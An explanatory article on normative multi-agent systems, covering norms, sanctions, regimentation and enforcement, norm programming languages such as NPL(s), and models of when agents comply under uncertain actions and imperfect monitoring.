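# Normative multi-agent systems: norms and sanctions for agents under uncertainty

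## What is a normative multi-agent system?

A normative multi-agent system is a group of autonomous programs or machines that share an environment and work under explicit rules about what each ought to do. Any of them can break a rule, and the system has some way of responding when one does. The idea comes from human institutions such as traffic law, contracts and lending libraries. Computer scientists have developed it since the 1990s for settings where no single programmer controls every participant, such as online markets, road traffic, factories and, more recently, groups of agents that run on language models.

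A bottling station described in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin et al., 2024) illustrates the parts of a normative multi-agent system. The station is in a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yogurt. Each order specifies a liquid and a range of acceptable fill levels. A program called the valve agent decides how long to hold the valve open by estimating the flow rate from the type of liquid and how badly the valve has clogged. Because liquids differ in viscosity and residue builds up over time, an opening time that filled the last bottle correctly may overfill or underfill the next.

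The valve program is an agent in the field's usual sense, a program or machine that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions towards a goal. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) separates an agent's controllable actions, which it chooses and performs, from uncontrollable ones, which come from the environment and change the agent's state regardless of what it chose. The program can control how long the valve opens but not the residue in the valve, at least from one bottle to the next. Other agents run the whole station and hand out the orders. Together, these agents form a multi-agent system because they act in the same environment.

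A norm is an explicit statement of what an agent is obliged, forbidden or permitted to do, and the agent can violate it. The station's main norm is an obligation to bring the level in each bottle within the range. It fits a template from the philosophers Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela, reproduced in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013): a member of kind F in group G ought to do task T in situation C. Here F is the valve agent, G the plant, T the filling and C the arrival of an order. A prohibition might forbid opening the valve when no bottle stands under it, and a permission might allow a cleaning cycle between orders.

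Permissions matter when more than one authority issues norms, though they can look redundant because an agent may do whatever no norm forbids. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre retell a case from the legal philosopher Bulygin, in which a king permits hunting on Saturdays and his minister then bans it for the whole week. The minister cannot change what the king has granted, so the ban has no effect on Saturdays. Similarly, a plant-wide permission to clean the valve would still hold despite a station's own rule against interruptions.

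A violation is behaviour or an outcome contrary to a norm, whether the agent intended it or not. In the plant that Yan and colleagues describe, an overfull bottle is a violation even if the valve agent did everything a careful agent could have done. A sanction is a reaction to a violation, or to compliance, that is meant to promote compliance, so it can be a reward or a penalty. One sanction in the plant orders the valve agent to correct its flow estimate, and another starts a self-cleaning procedure, which is closer to maintenance than to punishment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes social norms from conventions by the expectation of sanctions. It distinguishes moral rules from both because people follow them out of conviction, whatever others do.

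### Regimentation and enforcement

Suppose a city wants to keep cars out of a street. It can close the road with a barrier, or leave it open and fine anyone who drives on it. The barrier is an example of regimentation, which makes violations impossible, while the fine is an example of enforcement, which leaves violations possible but involves watching for them and responding with sanctions. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), credit this distinction to Jones and Sergot and use "regulation" for the option that lets agents disobey. They argue that a constraint an agent cannot break is more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm.

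In practice the barrier is rarely perfect. Andrighetto and colleagues compare a train that passengers can board without a ticket, at the risk of an inspection, with a metro station whose gates open only for ticket holders. Even there, a determined passenger can break through the gates. Obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions. A designer can implement a prohibition by blocking the forbidden action, but can't force an autonomous agent to perform a required one, so only incentives remain. Grossi and colleagues give the example of returning library books within two weeks.

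Norms are harder to regiment when an action's outcome depends on chance. Another example from Grossi and colleagues is a norm that forbids throwing a six with a die, which can be regimented in advance only by forbidding the throw altogether. The filling station's norm about fill levels has the same structure, since the only way to ensure that the valve never misses the range is to keep it closed. Grossi and colleagues' alternative is to allow the throw and undo it if a six comes up. They call this a retarded precondition because the check comes after the action. It works for a database, which can roll back an update. The filling station can throw away an overfull bottle, but it cannot recover the time or, probably, the milk.

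Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes this point for buildings, where a norm may require a room to stay within a temperature band. A checking system can refuse any command that its model predicts will take the room outside the band. The temperature can still leave the band if the model omits a disturbance or its errors are larger than it allows for, so blocking commands regiments the commands but not the physical state. Ghoroghi therefore asks for a certified fallback for the equipment whenever the checker refuses a command, and for monitoring after every command it allows. This means that regimentation under uncertainty still needs some of the mechanisms used for enforcement.

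One reason to leave violations possible, even where a designer could block them, is that general rules do not fit every situation. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, warn against a natural tendency to build norms into the system as hard limits. Norms cannot cover every case or avoid every conflict with other norms, and sometimes compliance does not benefit the system. For example, a road barrier stops ambulances as well as commuters. Agents can also judge for themselves whether to comply. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming norm-aware agents*, designed a programming language for agents that weigh their goals against their norms and may accept a sanction when obeying would prevent them from achieving an important goal.

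A norm that agents can break also produces a useful record of violations, which a closed road does not. Boella and colleagues argue that a rise in violations is typically a reason to change or remove the norm rather than enforce it harder.

The main argument for regimentation is predictability. Agents make mistakes, and blocking forbidden actions saves the designer from having to deal with them. But Grossi and colleagues point out that the people who write rules also make mistakes, and write them in uncertain circumstances. They say this is why most people prefer enforcement, "at least, when the legal system is reliable". Enforcement needs a monitor that is right often enough and a sanction that arrives in time to matter. Where one violation could do irreparable damage, blocking the command is better than imposing a fine afterwards, even though the block cannot guarantee the outcome.

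### Three sources of uncertainty

An action's effects can be uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that the best setting available to the valve agent still leaves 50 of every 1,000 bottles outside the range. A perfectly obedient agent would then commit 50 violations per 1,000 bottles. A worse agent would commit more, but the count depends on both the valve and the agent, and a single bottle outside the range doesn't prove that the agent chose badly.

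Monitors make mistakes. A monitor's detection rate is the probability that it reports a violation that occurred, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports one when none occurred. Suppose the level sensor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. It reports 45 of the 50 bad bottles and 38 of the 950 good ones. Nearly half of its 83 reports are therefore false, although the sensor seems fairly accurate. A station that sanctioned the agent for every report would do so 83 times, even though the agent could not have chosen better.

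Errors can come from agents as well as hardware. Andrighetto and colleagues observe that agents do the monitoring, so other agents can influence it, and some may manage to block a sanction altogether. Ghoroghi treats the checking system as an institution that itself needs governing, with an auditor and recourse for those it wrongly blocks. Any such arrangement has to distinguish what happened from what the monitor reported, because otherwise the idea of a mistaken sanction would make no sense. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which studies groups of agents that receive their goals in ordinary language, makes this distinction formally. It assumes a function that returns 1 if the record of an agent's behaviour violates the norms and 0 if it does not. The enforcement mechanism is separate and relies on evidence, in this case reports by other agents, which can lead to the removal of the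 agent they accuse.

The agents' preferences may also be unknown. Noriega and colleagues list this among the conditions that make norms useful: the system does not control the agents' motives or internal decisions, and some agents may be malicious or incompetent. A fine of €100 that is certain to be imposed deters a driver who values a short cut at €50 but not one who values it at €200, and the city cannot tell the two drivers apart. Ghoroghi notes that such sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. How much uncertainty about preferences matters depends on who built the agents. A plant's operator may know exactly what its valve agent is trying to achieve, while the operator of a marketplace open to strangers' software knows very little about what those agents want.

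These uncertainties are hard to tell apart from the outside because they can all produce the same report. A report of an overfull bottle may come from a clogged valve, a drifting sensor, or an agent that prefers speed to accuracy. Cleaning would fix the valve, recalibration would fix the sensor, and a stiffer penalty might change the agent's behavior.

### Origins of the field

Early work avoided most of this trouble by assuming that agents obey the norms. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a Stanford building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each with its own programmer. No one person could program them all, and if the robots had to negotiate every encounter, they might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, such as keeping to the right of the path. If every programmer obeys it, the robots avoid head-on collisions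 without a referee or negotiation.

A stricter law lets each robot rely more on what the others will do, but leaves it fewer actions to choose from. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied this trade-off for robots on an n by n grid. One law sends every robot around a single winding circuit. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a nearby square. A more elaborate law, with one-way lanes and priority rules, lets a robot reach a goal t steps away in t + 2n time units, plus a term that grows more slowly than n, provided there are few robots for the size of the grid. For a goal n steps away, that is roughly three times as long as the robot would need if it were alone. They also proved that finding a useful law automatically is, in general, NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

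All of this happens at design time. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later raised the sharper concern that some laws may be irrational to follow if each agent has a different designer.

Logicians had noticed a similar gap. In 1993 Meyer and Wieringa, who worked on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), complained that specifications of computer systems often just ruled out illegal behaviour, and so left open what should happen when it occurred. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) took up this complaint in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* and described norms as soft constraints, which the system has to monitor and back with sanctions or rewards. Under their definition, from a 2005 workshop in Hatfield, England, a normative multi-agent system is one in which agents can decide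 whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative system specifies how, and how far, agents can modify them.

A second workshop, held in 2007 at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, replaced this with a list of mechanisms for representing, communicating, creating, changing, enforcing and deliberating about norms, and for detecting when an agent breaks or fulfils one. Boella and colleagues (2008) interpreted the change as a shift from a legal to an interactionist view. In the legal view, norms come from above, and agents often comply because of sanctions. In the interactionist view, norms can emerge from agents' own interactions, and blame or exclusion may replace formal penalties. The participants' preferences had shifted in the same direction. When they voted on scenarios for future work, more than half chose social settings such as virtual communities, and fewer than a fifth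 chose electronic commerce with central institutions.

The bottling station falls between the two views. Its designers set the tolerance range, but the agents monitor and sanction one another.

The volume by Andrighetto and colleagues, which grew out of a 2012 Dagstuhl seminar with some forty invited specialists, includes a third definition, drawn from the social sciences, alongside the other two and does not choose among them. It also left open what "explicitly represented" means. On the strong reading, the agents and the system hold the norms in a form they can inspect and reason about; on the weak reading, the norms need only appear in the system's specification. The reason for the strong reading, given by Grossi and colleagues, is that otherwise any requirement counts as a norm and the word becomes useless. If the tolerance range were only a constant in the valve's code, the valve agent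 could not weigh it against its other goals. Explicit norms need not be formal, however. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* they are plain sentences in the agents' prompts, such as an instruction not to post toxic content.

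## How are norms and sanctions written down, and who applies them?

A plain instruction such as "do not post toxic content" doesn't specify who should respond to a violation, how quickly, or which excuses count. A designer who wants a program to track compliance has to settle these points in advance, and researchers have built several languages for this purpose. One of them is NPL(s), where the "(s)" stands for sanctions. Yan and colleagues designed it and then used it for the filling plant. It extends the Normative Programming Language (NPL), which Hübner, Boissier and Bordini presented in *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations* (2011) as a simple language into which software could translate richer descriptions of an organisation's roles, groups and goals.

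### Norms and sanction rules in NPL(s)

A norm in NPL(s) has an activation condition and a consequence, which takes effect when the condition becomes true. The consequence is usually an obligation, written obligation(a, m, g, d). The addressee, agent a, must bring about the goal state g by the deadline d. The obligation remains in force only while the maintenance condition m is true.

In the library rule about returning books within two weeks, borrowing a book is the activation condition, the borrower is a, "the book is back" is g, and fourteen days is d. The designer might choose "the borrower is a member" as m.

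Every obligation starts active and ends in one of three states. It becomes fulfilled if the goal comes true before the deadline, unfulfilled if the deadline comes first, and inactive if the maintenance condition m stops holding. A borrower who resigns from the library on day ten therefore has an inactive obligation even if they still have the book, so the designer should have chosen a different m. A deadline can also be an event rather than a time. The documentation from moise-lang, the open-source project that publishes the interpreter, gives the example of having to do something before a room is full.

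An obligation's goal is a state of the world, so if a bottle is overfull, the valve agent has not fulfilled its obligation, however carefully it acted. NPL(s) also has no notation for probability. To require success 95% of the time, a designer would have to keep a tally of successes and failures and write the norm in terms of that tally.

A norm can refer to one or more sanction rules, which the interpreter checks when an obligation ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive. A designer can therefore attach a reward as easily as a penalty. Each sanction rule has a condition, a target and the content of the sanction, such as a fine of a certain size. Several norms can share a rule and pass it different values.

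NPL(s) also covers regimentation, through a consequence called a failure. The moise-lang documentation describes a failure as an unacceptable set of facts that should be reversed, so this form of regimentation works only where reversal is possible.

### Alice, Bob and the fine

Yan and colleagues illustrate the language with a small program about two agents, Alice and Bob. When a certain value rises above 5, Alice has three seconds to reach the goal b(0). The maintenance condition is "true", so nothing can cancel the obligation. If she misses the deadline, a sanction rule fines her an amount equal to the value, unless she is in an emergency. A second norm requires Bob to apply fines within two seconds, multiplied by a factor stored elsewhere in the system. If he fails, he should be removed under another sanction rule.

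The example then runs as follows.

1. The interpreter receives the fact that the value is 20. This is more than 5, so Alice's obligation becomes active.
2. Three seconds pass and Alice has not reached the goal. Her obligation becomes unfulfilled, and the interpreter checks the sanction rule for Alice with the value 20.
3. The interpreter finds no fact that Alice is in an emergency, so it adds a new fact: Alice is due a fine of 20.
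4. The stored factor is 10. Together with the fine, it activates the second norm, and Bob now has two seconds to make Alice pay 200.
5. If Bob does this, the story ends. If he doesn't, the interpreter adds the fact that Bob is due for removal from the system.

Yan and colleagues stress that the interpreter only computes that a sanction is due. Something else has to carry it out, whether by taking Alice's money or removing Bob. An agent could read the new fact and act on it, or the environment could respond automatically, as when a traffic camera issues a fine for running a red light. The new fact could also activate another norm, which is how Bob becomes involved.

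A further norm only shifts the problem, because Bob can disobey too. If another agent had a duty to remove Bob, that agent would also need someone to enforce its duty. Yan and colleagues end the chain by assuming that the environment can remove Bob without anyone's cooperation. Any system of this kind needs such a last step, or at least an agent that its designers trust to act without being threatened.

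A small omission can also remove the duty to apply a sanction. If nobody had stored the factor of 10, the fine of 20 would stay on record, but Bob would have no duty to apply it.

The emergency exception shows how errors can arise. The interpreter checks for a fact that Alice is in an emergency and, if it finds none, proceeds as though there were no emergency. If her distress call gets lost, she is still fined. If she reaches the goal in time but the report arrives a second late, her obligation still ends unfulfilled. All the interpreter's information about the world comes from outside, so "unfulfilled" means only that no report of success arrived in time. A false alarm from the level sensor at the bottling station would also lead to a wrongful sanction. A designer who anticipates such errors can guard against them in the sanction rule, for example by requiring two reports before a fine.

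### Other ways to attach a sanction to a norm

Before NPL(s), languages for normative agents usually tied sanctions more closely to norms. In NoA, an early language by Kollingbaum and Norman, a sanction is shorthand for an obligation on some agent to carry it out. The original NPL also treats sanctions as obligations. In either language, Alice's fine would exist only as Bob's duty to collect it. NPL(s) records the fine and the duty separately, so the system can represent a sanction that is due even when no agent is available to apply it.

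*Programming norm-aware agents* presents N-2APL, a language in which each norm includes its sanction. An obligation has a condition, a required state, a deadline and a sanction. In one example, a reviewer who is assigned a conference paper must return the review before the organisers notify the paper's authors, or go on a blacklist. The organisation monitors for violations and imposes the sanctions itself. It imposes the sanction for an obligation once, but the sanction for a prohibition at every violation, so someone who keeps submitting papers over the eight-page limit gets a rejection each time.

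Including the sanction in the norm makes the agent's decision easier. The reviewer receives the obligation and the threat of being blacklisted in the same message, and can weigh that threat against the consequences of neglecting a family emergency. An agent under NPL(s), by contrast, also has to predict whether the sanction rule's condition will hold.

The separate rule has an advantage when there are exceptions. In N-2APL, an emergency exception would naturally go in the norm's condition, but then a reviewer with an emergency has no obligation and commits no violation. In NPL(s), the reviewer would still commit a violation, which the system would record but not punish. A conference would need that record to count all late reviews, whatever the reason.

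Neither arrangement specifies how a sanction affects the original duty. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two traffic rules that both forbid crossing a red light, but the second treats paying a fine as compensation for a violation. They ask whether the rules conflict, and use the example to argue that checking for logical contradictions is not enough. A driver under the second rule could reasonably regard the fine as the price of crossing. Similarly, Alice's obligation ends once it is unfulfilled, so after paying 200 she no longer has to reach the goal, unless the designer adds a norm that requires it or the first norm activates again.

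### Proving that sanctions follow violations

A designer may want to know whether every violation will be sanctioned before switching a system on. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) presents a language that lets a computer check this. The organisation holds all the rules, and the agents don't need to understand them. The programmer doesn't need to know how the agents work internally, because the organisation responds only to what they do.

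The language separates brute facts, such as a passenger standing on a platform without a ticket, from institutional facts, such as a ticket violation. Counts-as rules define which brute facts count as violations, and sanction rules attach a new brute fact to each violation, in this case a fine of €25. A regimentation rule prevents the passenger from boarding the train without a ticket. When an agent attempts an action, the organisation works out what the action would change and refuses it if the result is forbidden. Otherwise it applies the counts-as rules and then the sanction rules. The fines are automatic, so no separate agent has to impose them.

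Aştefănoaei and colleagues wrote the train example in Maude, a programming system with a model checker, which is a tool that examines every possible run of a program. Their passenger's plan had two actions, entering the platform and boarding the train. The checker confirmed that a passenger who enters without a ticket always pays the fine. They had at first left out the regimentation rule, and the checker found a run in which the passenger boards without a ticket. Restoring the rule prevented this. But the passenger had no plan for buying a ticket, so the program halted with the passenger stuck on the platform, an outcome that the property they had checked did not rule out.

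Automatic sanctions can miss violations that the sanctions themselves cause. Suppose a driver runs a red light, and the system takes the fine from the driver's bank account, leaving the balance below the limit the bank permits. This violates the bank's rules. In the basic version of the language, the organisation finishes checking for violations before it imposes the fine, so it never applies the bank's penalty. Aştefănoaei and colleagues fixed this by repeatedly applying the rules that detect violations and the rules that impose sanctions until they produce nothing new. This guarantees that sanctions follow violations, but badly written rules can now trigger each other forever. Aştefănoaei and colleagues therefore also restrict how programmers write the rules, so that the process has to stop.

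In looser arrangements, monitoring runs alongside the agents and does not interrupt them after every action. A shop camera works like this, with the penalty coming some time after the theft. If the checks can also wait, a shopper could take something and put it back before anyone looks, and no violation would be recorded. Proving that sanctions still follow recorded violations requires assuming that the system doesn't neglect any applicable rule forever. Even then, the guarantee is weak in practice because the sanction only has to come eventually, so a fine that arrives ten years later would satisfy it.

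These proofs apply to particular programs and assume that the organisation has correct information about the state of the world. The train program, for example, does not allow for a faulty ticket scanner. A similar proof for the bottling station would require a model of the level sensor and its errors, and the result would be a probability.

The platforms that Alechina and colleagues surveyed in 2013 varied in their support for sanctions. AMELI and S-Moise+, two well-known systems for running agent organisations, prevented violations instead of sanctioning them. A later extension of S-Moise+ relied on reputation, though the survey found it unclear how this would work as a sanction. The organisation language 2OPL let programmers choose between blocking violations and sanctioning them, and it was defined precisely enough to allow proofs. The survey also reported that researchers had tried tools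 for checking sets of norms only on fairly small cases.

### From detecting a violation to revising a rule

Automatic fines leave no room for judgement. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) describes a fuller process with five roles: detector, evaluator, executor, controller and legislator. One agent can fill all five roles, or a different agent can fill each. The roles draw on two stores of information. De Jure contains the norms, the available sanctions and the links between them, while De Facto contains the violations observed, the sanctions applied and their results.

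In their example, three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, have solar panels. A broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to anyone who supplies at least 1,000 in a month, and 2 cents otherwise. None of the neighbours can reach 1,000 alone, so they agree to supply at least 350 each while they are on holiday. Together that would earn them $52.50. But Mary has ignored the manufacturer's advice on servicing, and her panel breaks down. If it supplies nothing, John and Joseph are left with 700 kilowatt-hours, worth $14.

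The detector notices what happened and checks whether it violates a norm. John and Joseph can do this easily, since they receive less money. In a larger system, the detector may see only part of what happens, because messages are confidential or nobody can tell who performed an action.

The evaluator decides which sanction to apply, if any. John has had good experiences with Mary, so he does not sanction her. Joseph has not dealt with her before, so he looks at how others usually respond and decides to tell people that she is unreliable.

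The executor carries out the decision and needs the power to do so. Joseph can spread the word himself, whereas a judge who sends someone to prison depends on the police. This dependence can make a sanction useless even when the decision is right. In the same electricity market, a customer with a good case against the broker may not sue because the courts are too slow. The broker can't punish a failing energy provider by leaving if no other provider in the region is large enough.

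The controller then records the sanction and monitors its effect. Joseph checks whether his warning has stopped Mary from finding new partners, and if it has, he rates this sanction more highly for similar cases. This is an odd measure of success, because it shows that the warning hurt Mary but not that she now services her panel. Nardin and colleagues do include the target's later behaviour in their general account of the controller, and that would be a better measure for Joseph to use.

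The legislator changes the norms and sanctions based on both stores. The stores can differ, for instance when the rules include a fine that nobody ever imposes. The legislator might then drop the fine, or find out why the evaluators avoid it.

Nardin and colleagues worked through this process only on paper. Yan and colleagues later implemented part of it in the filling plant, using belief-desire-intention agents, which have explicit beliefs, goals and plans they have committed to. The NPL(s) interpreter is the detector. Evaluation and execution are plans that start when the interpreter adds a new fact to an agent's beliefs, so two agents can respond differently to the same violation. The plant has no controller or legislator. Its executors always do what the evaluator decides, so disobedience, which was possible for Bob in the earlier example, does not arise.

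### Central and decentralised enforcement

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "institutions" for the special agents or frameworks that monitor, enforce and maintain norms. An institution can be a single office or many agents that watch one another.

*A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by whether an organisation outside the working agents or the agents themselves enforce the rules, and by whether the rules and the decisions about them sit in one place or several. If a single agent polices all the others, enforcement is centralised but still belongs to the agents. An organisation whose departments each have their own rules and enforcers is decentralised, although no working agent enforces anything. In this scheme, only an organisation can regiment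 agents, meaning block their choices, because autonomous agents can only influence one another's choices.

The second choice gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Rules | Enforcement decisions | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised | One place | One place | Bottlenecks |
| Semi-centralised | Several places | One place | Rules that contradict each other |
| Semi-decentralised | One place | Several places | Different decisions under the same rule |
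| Fully decentralised | Several places | Several places | Both kinds of inconsistency |

A central enforcer can apply rules consistently because it doesn't have to negotiate their meaning with anyone, but it can handle only so many cases. Suppose it needs half a second to decide a case, and three cases arrive every second. The backlog grows by one case a second, so after a minute a new case has to wait about thirty seconds. That is far too long when Alice has three seconds to comply and Bob has two seconds to respond. Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, add that a central system has a single point of failure, since all enforcement stops if the enforcer breaks down.

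Agents that enforce norms themselves can share the work and use local knowledge. John, for example, knows Mary's record, which a distant regulator might not. But one neighbour forgives Mary and the other gives her a bad reputation for the same failure under the same agreement. A shared set of rules would not have prevented this, because John and Joseph agreed about the rule but had different experiences of her.

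Even enforcers who would judge alike can fail to sanction repeat violations if they keep separate records. Suppose a rule suspends an agent after its third violation, and four enforcers each keep their own count. An agent could commit eight violations, two in front of each enforcer, without being suspended. The enforcers could pool their records, but the shared record might become the new bottleneck.

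Adding enforcers can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose two of them watch the bottling station, each with its own sensor, and either can impose a sanction. If both sensors have the 90% detection rate and 4% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, and their errors are independent, together they catch 99% of the bad bottles. But they also wrongly report nearly 8% of the good ones, or about 74 out of 950, compared with 38 for a single sensor. Requiring both to agree would cut the false reports to one or two, but they would then catch only 81% of the bad bottles.

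Agents without a central authority also have to agree on what should follow a violation. Zappia, Muzaffarov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Secondary Norm from Distributed Interaction of Autonomous Agents*, call these rules secondary norms. They consider both designing such norms and getting agents to accept them unsolved problems in decentralised systems, and are using simulations to study whether the norms can arise from the agents' own interactions.

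Most existing software leaves enforcement to an organisation. Of the eleven frameworks that Yan and colleagues classified, eight are organisation-held, and three of those are fully centralised. Only two are agent-held, including Yan and colleagues' own. The remaining one, ANTE, combines the two approaches. Its agents negotiate contracts with each other, and a central component monitors the contracts and applies the sanctions. This division seems sensible where agents know best what they need from each other but can't be trusted to judge their own disputes. Yan and colleagues have not yet compared the benefits of the different designs, so designers have little besides arguments like this one to help them choose.

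The choice need not be permanent. *A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, March 2026) presents a prototype for a skateboard assembly line. The system can respond to a bottleneck by assigning enforcement to more agents or by skipping the evaluation step. Skipping evaluation saves time, but it also removes the step at which someone could have noticed that Alice had an emergency.

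## When does an agent comply if its actions and the monitoring are both uncertain?

An interpreter can compute that Alice is due a fine of 20, but she decides whether to try to avoid it. Her decision depends on how much effort it would take, how much that effort would improve her chances, and how often the monitor makes mistakes. These factors fit into one inequality if the agent maximises its expected payoff (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities).

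### The compliance condition

Suppose the valve agent can test the flow before it fills a bottle. The test takes time, and the designer rewards the agent for speed, so testing reduces its reward by g. A bottle misses the permitted range with probability v0 without the test and v1 with it. The level sensor has a detection rate of a and a false-alarm rate of b, and the agent receives a sanction of s for each report. (These letters are unrelated to those in NPL(s).)

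If the agent skips the test, the sensor may correctly report a bad bottle, with probability v0·a, or wrongly report a good one, with probability (1 − v0)·b. The expected costs of the two choices are therefore:

- without care: s[v0·a + (1 − v0)·b] = s[b + v0(a − b)]
- with care: g + s[v1·a + (1 − v1)·b] = g + s[b + v1(a − b)]

The term s·b appears in both lines and cancels. Taking care is at least as good as not taking care when

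**g ≤ s(v0 − v1)(a − b)**

The first bracket is how much care reduces the chance of a violation, and the second is how much a violation raises the chance of a report.

Suppose g = 3, v0 = 0.5, v1 = 0.1, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05. Care lowers the chance of a report from 47.5% to 13.5%, a difference of 34 percentage points, so the sanction has to be at least 3/0.34, or about 8.8. If care prevented every violation and carelessness always caused one, the same sensor would need a sanction of only about 3.5. With the original valve and a perfect sensor, the sanction would have to be at least 7.5. In this example, the unreliable valve matters much more than the unreliable sensor.

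With a sanction of 8.8, the careful agent still incurs about 1.2 in sanctions per bottle on average, and a third of the reports against it are about good bottles.

No sanction deters carelessness when the detection rate a equals the false-alarm rate b. A sensor that reports half of all bottles at random has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so doubling the fine doubles the expected fine for careful and careless agents alike. If b were higher than a, the fine would encourage violations.

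The same happens when v0 equals v1, for instance because residue breaks off in the valve at moments no test can predict. If the test cuts the chance of a bad bottle only from 50% to 49%, the sanction would have to be about 353. An operator in that position should clean or replace the valve.

A reward works the same way as a fine. If the agent receives a bonus of 8.8 for every bottle the sensor does not report, the test raises its chance of the bonus by the same 34 percentage points.

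All these probabilities are the agent's own estimates. If the agent believes the sensor catches only 45% of bad bottles, the sanction has to be nearly 19, even if the true detection rate is 90%. The condition also assumes the agent cannot tamper with the sensor and has enough to lose for the sanction to be collected.

### Planning over many decisions

The inequality treats each bottle separately, but some sanctions also take away future opportunities, so the strength of the threat depends on the agent's remaining goals. A Markov decision process can represent this. It consists of the states an agent may be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Solving it produces a policy, which specifies an action for every state.

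*Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) shows how an agent can take norms into account when it plans. The agent starts with a model of the world without norms. For each norm it would consider breaking, it copies the model and changes the copy to describe the world after the sanction, where some actions may be unavailable or less likely to succeed. It then connects the copies to the original. Suppose a forbidden action leads to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the enforcers detect the violation with probability 0.2. In the connected model, the action leads to the sanctioned version of that state with probability 0.12 and to the ordinary version with probability 0.48. Standard planning algorithms can solve the connected model, and the resulting policy shows which norms are worth breaking.

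The agent can consider breaking only some norms. For the rest, it deletes the forbidden actions from its model or, where an action is obligatory, all the alternatives. It may therefore obey a norm that it would profit from breaking, because it never calculated the profit.

Whether an agent that plans ahead complies can depend on how many tasks it has left. Suppose a courier robot earns 6 per delivery by the permitted route and 8 through a forbidden corridor. Each trip through the corridor carries a 10% risk of detection, after which the robot permanently loses access to the lift and earns only 4 per delivery. On its last trip it takes the corridor, since it has no future deliveries to protect. If seven more trips will follow the current one, access to the lift is worth about 21, so a 10% risk of losing it is an expected loss of about 2.1. This is slightly more than the 2 the robot would gain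 from the corridor, so it obeys. If only six will follow, access is worth about 19 and the expected loss is about 1.9, so it takes the corridor. The robot therefore obeys the norm until it has seven trips left, including the current one, and then breaks it on every trip until it is caught.

Suppose the monitor also makes mistakes, and 5% of trips by the permitted route lead to the same ban. The robot will now take the corridor on every trip, however many remain. Obeying reduces the risk of a ban by only 5 points instead of 10. Access to the lift is also worth less, because even an obedient robot will probably lose it eventually. The value of access never reaches 40, so a 5-point reduction in risk is never worth the 2 that the robot gives up by obeying.

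The 2010 model has no false alarms, so it would not capture this effect. A designer could add false alarms by also giving permitted actions a branch in which the agent is sanctioned.

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) developed the approach into the normative Markov decision process, which represents the norms explicitly. They applied it to electronic contracts, with an example from a simulated market for aircraft parts and services. Before signing, an agent computes the policy it would follow under the contract, its expected gain, and the risk that it will violate the contract's norms. Even an agent that intends to comply needs to know this risk, because the uncertain outcomes of its actions can put it in breach.

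A later version, by Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, defines a norm by its type (obligation or prohibition), the states in which it applies, the target states among those, and the sanction. An agent violates a prohibition by being in a target state, and an obligation by being in any other state where the norm applies. A sanction can include a penalty and a forced move to another state. The detection probability can differ between norms and between states, so an agent may behave differently where it knows the monitoring is weak. This version has no false-alarm rate either.

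They tested it on agents that travel along lanes one cell at a time. Each of eight lanes had a compulsory direction, and an agent caught going the wrong way received a penalty and had to turn round. Every move had a 1% chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. The agents knew the probability of detection per time step, which the experimenters varied from 1% to 13%, mainly to study the enforcer's monitoring costs.

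Those detection rates apply to each move, so the risk of being caught grows with the length of the shortcut. If every move succeeds, an agent that takes a ten-cell wrong-way shortcut escapes detection about 74% of the time at a 3% rate, but only about 25% of the time at 13%. The forced turn can also be worse for the agent than the penalty, because the agent loses the distance it has gained.

Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, compare self-interested agents with agents that always comply. The comparison measures how much an agent gives up by obeying and how much harder the norms make its planning. In all of these models the agent needs the probabilities before it can plan, whereas Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities*, let the agent learn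 from experience.

### Fixed priorities

Other agents settle conflicts between norms and goals without calculating payoffs. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of earlier agent models. Each of the four components is a set of if-then rules. The agent starts with its observations and applies one rule at a time, accepting each conclusion unless it contradicts something already accepted. The designer fixes the order of the components, and in a conflict the earlier component takes precedence. Beliefs normally come first, because an agent that put its desires before its beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking.

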